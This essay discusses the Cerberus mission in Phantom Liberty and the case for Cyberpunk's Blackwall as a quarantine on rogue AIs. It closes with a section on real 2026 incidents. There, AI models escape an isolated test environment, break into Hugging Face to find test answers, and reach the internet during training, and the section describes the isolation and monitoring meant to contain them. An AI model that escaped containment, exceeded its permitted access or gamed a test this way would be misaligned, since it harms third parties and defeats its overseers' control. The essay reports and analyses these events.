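In a post on 30 November 2026, Paweł Sasko, the expansion's quest director, called the mission "an intentional and targeted change of the genre", as GamesRadar+'s *Cyberpunk 2077 lead says Phantom Liberty's scariest mission* reported the next day. The designers gradually removed the minimap and the markers that show where to go, and eventually Silverhand, whose ghost has shared V's head for the whole game. Songbird had already switched him off once, at the start of the expansion, so an attentive player knows that she can switch him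 off.

The team planned a fight with the robot for a long time, but the level designer Miles Tost told Purslow that they dropped it because they couldn't get it to work. Paweł Gąska, who took over the quest design, said that beating the robot would have felt like a victory, and the team wanted players to feel only that they had survived. Both explanations can be true, and the technical failure probably made the artistic choice easier.

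The hunter is quite simple. In the first part of the bunker, the game checks which of five rooms V is in, then picks a random patrol route that passes through it. "Really the robot is just on a walk," Tost said. Flashing lights help players find hiding places, and a V trained in stealth makes less noise.

In *W tamtej chwili Redzi celowo złamali zasady Cyberpunka 2077* (2026), Mateusz Łysoń argues that the studio let players experience how powerless people are against an AI from behind the Blackwall, instead of just telling them. Łysoń adds that this works because it happens once, and that a game that disarmed its players every few hours would only annoy them. This is a convincing account of the fear, but an indestructible robot with no AI in it would have frightened players in much the same way, and they finish the mission knowing almost nothing about the mind they ran from.

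V never defeats the Cerberus, but talks to Songbird, who is exhausted and finally gives in, calls off the hunt and powers down the robot. It isn't clear whether the AI obeys her or loses its body when the power goes. If it obeys, it was never fully rogue, and the only person with any control over it was, in Gąska's words, "an unstable individual" with an open connection to the other side of the Blackwall.

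## The Blackwall and the case for quarantine

Songbird could wake the Cerberus only because she had a way through the Blackwall. *Cyberpunk 2077*'s database, which the Cyberpunk Wiki reproduces, describes the Blackwall as "a powerful artificial intelligence with only one job", which is to keep rogue AIs out of whatever survived the DataKrash. According to the wiki, it seals off the contaminated parts of the NET with Black ICE.

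### NetWatch and the missing twenty years

NetWatch, an international agency that polices the NET, created the Blackwall. According to the wiki, NetWatch grew out of an older system in which programs called Angels monitored traffic across the NET and looked into anything odd before a human had to. NetWatch was already dealing with criminal netrunners and rogue AIs when the early fugitives were hiding in relay stations. TheGamer, drawing on an interview with Mateusz Tomaszkiewicz, a quest director on the video game, reports that the United Nations created NetWatch to repair the damage Bartmoss did, but the wiki's account makes that order of events doubtful.

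The wall's date is less certain. According to the game's database, NetWatch's netrunners designed it in response to the DataKrash, which suggests that it followed directly from the crash. According to fans' histories of the setting, NetWatch first tried and failed to regain control of the AIs, then secretly began work on the wall in 2044, some twenty years after the crash. *Cyberpunk RED* is set in or around 2045 (R. Talsorian Games, 2025). If the fans' date is right, the project is about a year old during a RED campaign, and hardly anyone outside NetWatch has heard of it.

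The wiki's footnotes also support this, since they cite the video game for the Blackwall and not the RED rulebook. A gamemaster whose characters chat about the Blackwall in a Night City bar is therefore probably borrowing from 2077. Those characters would instead know that the Old NET is deadly and that nobody sensible goes there. For the two decades before the wall, the main protection was presumably that the city networks were isolated and the connections between them were bad.

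People in the setting disagree about whether AIs helped build the wall. The wiki calls this a persistent rumour. Some fans' histories state it as fact and name the helpers as ghosts and transcendental sentiences, although the latter may not exist. TheGamer has a weaker version, in which some people believe NetWatch succeeded only because the AIs let it.

The rumour makes some sense, because a barrier that keeps AIs out of human networks also keeps NetWatch and the corporations out of the Old NET, and a ghost that escaped from Arasaka has good reason to want that. According to the wiki, AIs behind the wall also constantly probe it for weaknesses. This seems to contradict the rumour, but the Old NET's inhabitants are so varied that some could have helped build the wall while others try to break it.

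### The argument for a wall

The case for quarantine can be put as four premises:

1. People can neither destroy the rogue AIs nor control them.
2. Rogue AIs would do grave harm if they got into the networks that people use.
3. It is possible to cut the Old NET off from those networks.
4. The barrier can stay stronger than what it holds back.

If all four are true, walling off the Old NET looks like the best option left. Each of them is open to doubt.

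### Destroying them or making a deal

AIs in the setting kill each other for space, and V can destroy Delamain's core, but killing every AI is difficult. Tomaszkiewicz told TheGamer that the authorities couldn't shut down the old web because "there were too many servers across the world". An AI that can send out compressed copies of itself needs only one of those servers to survive, so a purge that reached 99% of them might achieve very little.

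Some AIs cooperate with people without being controlled. Alt Cunningham, who was once human, makes bargains with them. According to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, most paths through *Cyberpunk 2077* end with the player infecting Arasaka's systems with a rogue AI, so the heroes usually win by working with the kind of mind the wall is meant to exclude. A wall also treats ex-military weapons and the ghosts of people whom corporations killed with Soulkiller the same way, so the ghosts would be imprisoned a second time by people who had no complaint against them.

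A defender of the wall can answer that an AI's cooperation doesn't give humans control over it. Cunningham helps when it suits her, and the forced merger in Mikoshi is a reason not to rely on her. The Encyclopedia also mentions AIs in the game that pose as voodoo gods. Such AIs could presumably pose as friends too, and NetWatch has no test to distinguish them from real ones.

This reply justifies keeping the wall shut while somebody looks for a test, but it is a much weaker case for keeping it shut forever. A medical quarantine also holds healthy people, but it ends after a fixed time or a negative result. None of these accounts of the Blackwall includes an end date or a way to let a harmless mind out. Nobody seems to have asked the ghosts whether they want to leave, though many might not, since Cunningham's Ghost World is a refuge.

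### How much harm they would do

The Fourth Corporate War and the R.A.B.I.D.S. are the obvious evidence that hostile programs can wreck a network. But in both cases people were using the software as a weapon, so these cases are weaker evidence of what an AI would do if people left it alone.

The AIs are only part of the reason for the Old NET's terrible reputation. TV Tropes, a fan-written site about fiction, describes it as so overwhelming that an unprepared visitor can go mad there "even without the AIs getting involved". Tomaszkiewicz says that no netrunner who tried to breach the wall has returned to describe what they saw, which is a reason to stay away but also means that nobody can say what killed them. He adds that nobody really knows how advanced the AIs are, because they have run unchecked for many years.

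Better evidence is Blackwall Gateway, a hack built into the Militech Canto cyberdeck that the player can use as a weapon. The game's text, as reproduced on the character-planning site Nukes & Dragons, says the hack spreads to five enemies within 20 metres, "causing lethal damage to cyberware and neural systems". Almost everyone in Night City has implants of some kind, so such software could kill nearly anyone.

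This makes the premise fairly strong even if most rogue AIs are harmless, because a handful of hostile ones in the networks of 2077 could kill a lot of people before anyone identified them. *Phantom Liberty* leaves little doubt that some are dangerous.

### Cutting off a network that is already in pieces

If no physical line connects a city's network to the Old NET, nothing can get through and the city doesn't need a firewall. If a line does exist, cutting it would be cheaper and more reliable than building an AI to watch it.

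People probably built a wall instead of cutting every line because they wanted to keep some of them. Tomaszkiewicz describes the plan as containing the old web and creating a safe new network, though a slower and smaller one. The database puts the wall around "the remnants of the Net that survived the Krash". On that account, the human side was once part of the same network and probably still shares equipment with the part that NetWatch abandoned. Cutting every line would also end the slow exchange of data between cities.

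Isolated city networks hardly need a Blackwall, and the world of RED gets by more or less this way. Restoring a large, fast network requires a filter between people and the AIs, and a filter can fail in ways that a missing cable can't. NetWatch had to choose between safety and convenience, and the wall is a compromise between them.

This doesn't explain everything. The franchise has always treated the NET partly as a place, with regions and borders that netrunners cross, so it can need a wall even where there is no physical connection to block. Readers who want the technology to make sense will have to accept some inconsistency.

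### A guard that has to win every time

The premise that the barrier can stay stronger than the AIs it holds back is the weakest of the four. The AIs probe the wall constantly and need to succeed only once, so even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up. If, for illustration, that risk is a constant *p*, the wall's chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a risk of 1% a year, the wall has a 72% chance of lasting the 32 years from 2045 to 2077 and a 37% chance of lasting a century. With a risk of 5%, it has only a 19% chance of reaching 2077. Assuming a constant risk may be too optimistic, because the AIs can learn from each failed attempt, though the wall might learn as well.

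The wall is still standing in 2077, which counts against the higher figure. But it would also be standing if the AIs tolerate it, as rumoured, so we can't tell from its survival whether it is strong or merely suits them.

The Blackwall itself is also a risk. It may not hold unless it is clever enough to hold back godlike minds, but if it is that clever, NetWatch has a godlike mind of its own to control, sitting between everyone's home network and the Old NET. If the Blackwall is an AI in the setting's strict sense, the problem is worse, because it has desires and, after decades of fighting other AIs, might come to want something besides its "only one job".

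The Blackwall's narrow job helps, because the wall can be hard to get through without being cleverer than the AIs it keeps out. Its designers could choose where to defend and put Black ICE wherever something might get through. Black ICE can be dangerous without being very intelligent, as a Hellhound in RED is to a netrunner. The wall may be an AI only in the limited sense that the dedicated controllers are, and they are barely self-aware. That would make it easier to trust, but it would also make it more dependent on its original design, because a system with little understanding would struggle with an attack that nobody had foreseen.

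### Opening the wall from the human side

All four premises are about the AIs and the wall, and they leave out the people on the near side, who make the holes in *Cyberpunk 2077*. According to the database, "Officially, nobody ever ventures beyond the Blackwall", but the rest of the entry strongly implies that some people do. The wiki names three groups that illegally tamper with rogue AIs: the corporation Night Corp and two gangs, Maelstrom and the Voodoo Boys.

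The Voodoo Boys are based in Night City's Pacifica district. Tomaszkiewicz describes them as more elusive than other gangs and more interested in the NET and the wall than in territory. They enter the NET through their implants, which lets them react to threats in real time, but a mistake can fry their brains. He compares going to the wall to suicide and says this is why the city respects the gang so much. The Voodoo Boys want the lost data and old programs on the far side, and above all the AIs. They accept that the AIs may be dangerous but think people could enlist them to help humanity progress.

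In the game, the Voodoo Boys need V because V carries a digital copy of Silverhand's mind, and Cunningham might answer someone she used to know. A NetWatch agent, Bryce Mosley, is working against the gang, and V can side with either. The choice matters a great deal to the gang, but V talks to Cunningham either way. NetWatch can't prevent this contact across the wall, though it can punish people for making it.

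Songbird's case is worse for NetWatch because she has a government behind her. In *Phantom Liberty* she works for Rosalind Myers, president of the New United States, who has repeatedly had her reach through the Blackwall to use what lies behind it as a weapon. The contact is destroying her body and mind, and much of the plot follows her search for a cure. She also uses this access to wake the Cerberus. The wall never falls in this story, but humans open a way through it by using Songbird.

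These two breaches need different remedies. The Voodoo Boys are curious and think NetWatch is wrong about the AIs, so better information might change their minds, although the wall makes such information almost impossible to get. Myers already believes the AIs are dangerous and wants one for that reason, as a weapon no rival can match. The more frightening the AIs are, the more a government will want one on its side. The argument for quarantine therefore needs a fifth premise, that nobody with enough skill or power will want to open the wall, and the game gives good reason to think this is false.

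### Confining real AI models in 2026

A similar incident outside fiction became public in July 2026. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published by the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

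The press quickly compared the incident to science fiction. A Fortune (2026) reporter called a printout of the incident report a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel". On Kotaku, *OpenAI’s Models Hacked Into Another Company’s System On Their Own* (Shepard, 2026) connected the incident to Mike Pondsmith's line that *Cyberpunk* "is a warning, not an aspiration". Pondsmith was talking about the game in an earlier interview with NME, not about OpenAI.

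Headlines also used the word "rogue", as in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). If "rogue" means uncontrolled, the word fits the models while they were loose, but they had no purpose of their own comparable to survival or gaining a physical body. OpenAI describes them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test it had set them.

OpenAI then deactivated the most capable model involved, an internal research prototype, encrypted it, and restricted researchers' access to it. NetWatch builds a wall because it can't do this to the rogue AIs. OpenAI owned the model and knew where it was, so the premise that people can neither destroy nor control the AI was false in this case. Confining one model before release is a different task from walling off many AIs that are already loose.

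The premise about the strength of the barrier carries over much better. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in October to end internet access for its most advanced models during training. OpenAI explained its reasoning on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarizes in detail. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on alignment alone (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm.

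Isolation had already failed a second time by then. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access during training. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The automatic stop probably matters more, since most of the delay in September came after a person had begun investigating.

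OpenAI also uses its own strongest models to continuously search for gaps in the containment by attacking it. This is a tamer version of the constant probing of the Blackwall, and it lets the defenders learn about weak spots first. Hugging Face used AI to detect the July intrusion and then to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. AI guards are now used outside fiction, and so far they seem to help. Still, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), OpenAI concedes that even several layers of isolation can't guarantee that a more capable model will be contained.

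The biggest difference is that OpenAI plans to let its models out of isolation, while NetWatch never planned to release its AIs and so never had to find out which of them would behave well. Once a model has passed a safety review, OpenAI's employees start using it outside the isolated environment, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this step a major change in risk. After a further review, the model may be released to the public. Isolation gives OpenAI time to test a model, but what happens afterwards depends increasingly on how well the model behaves.
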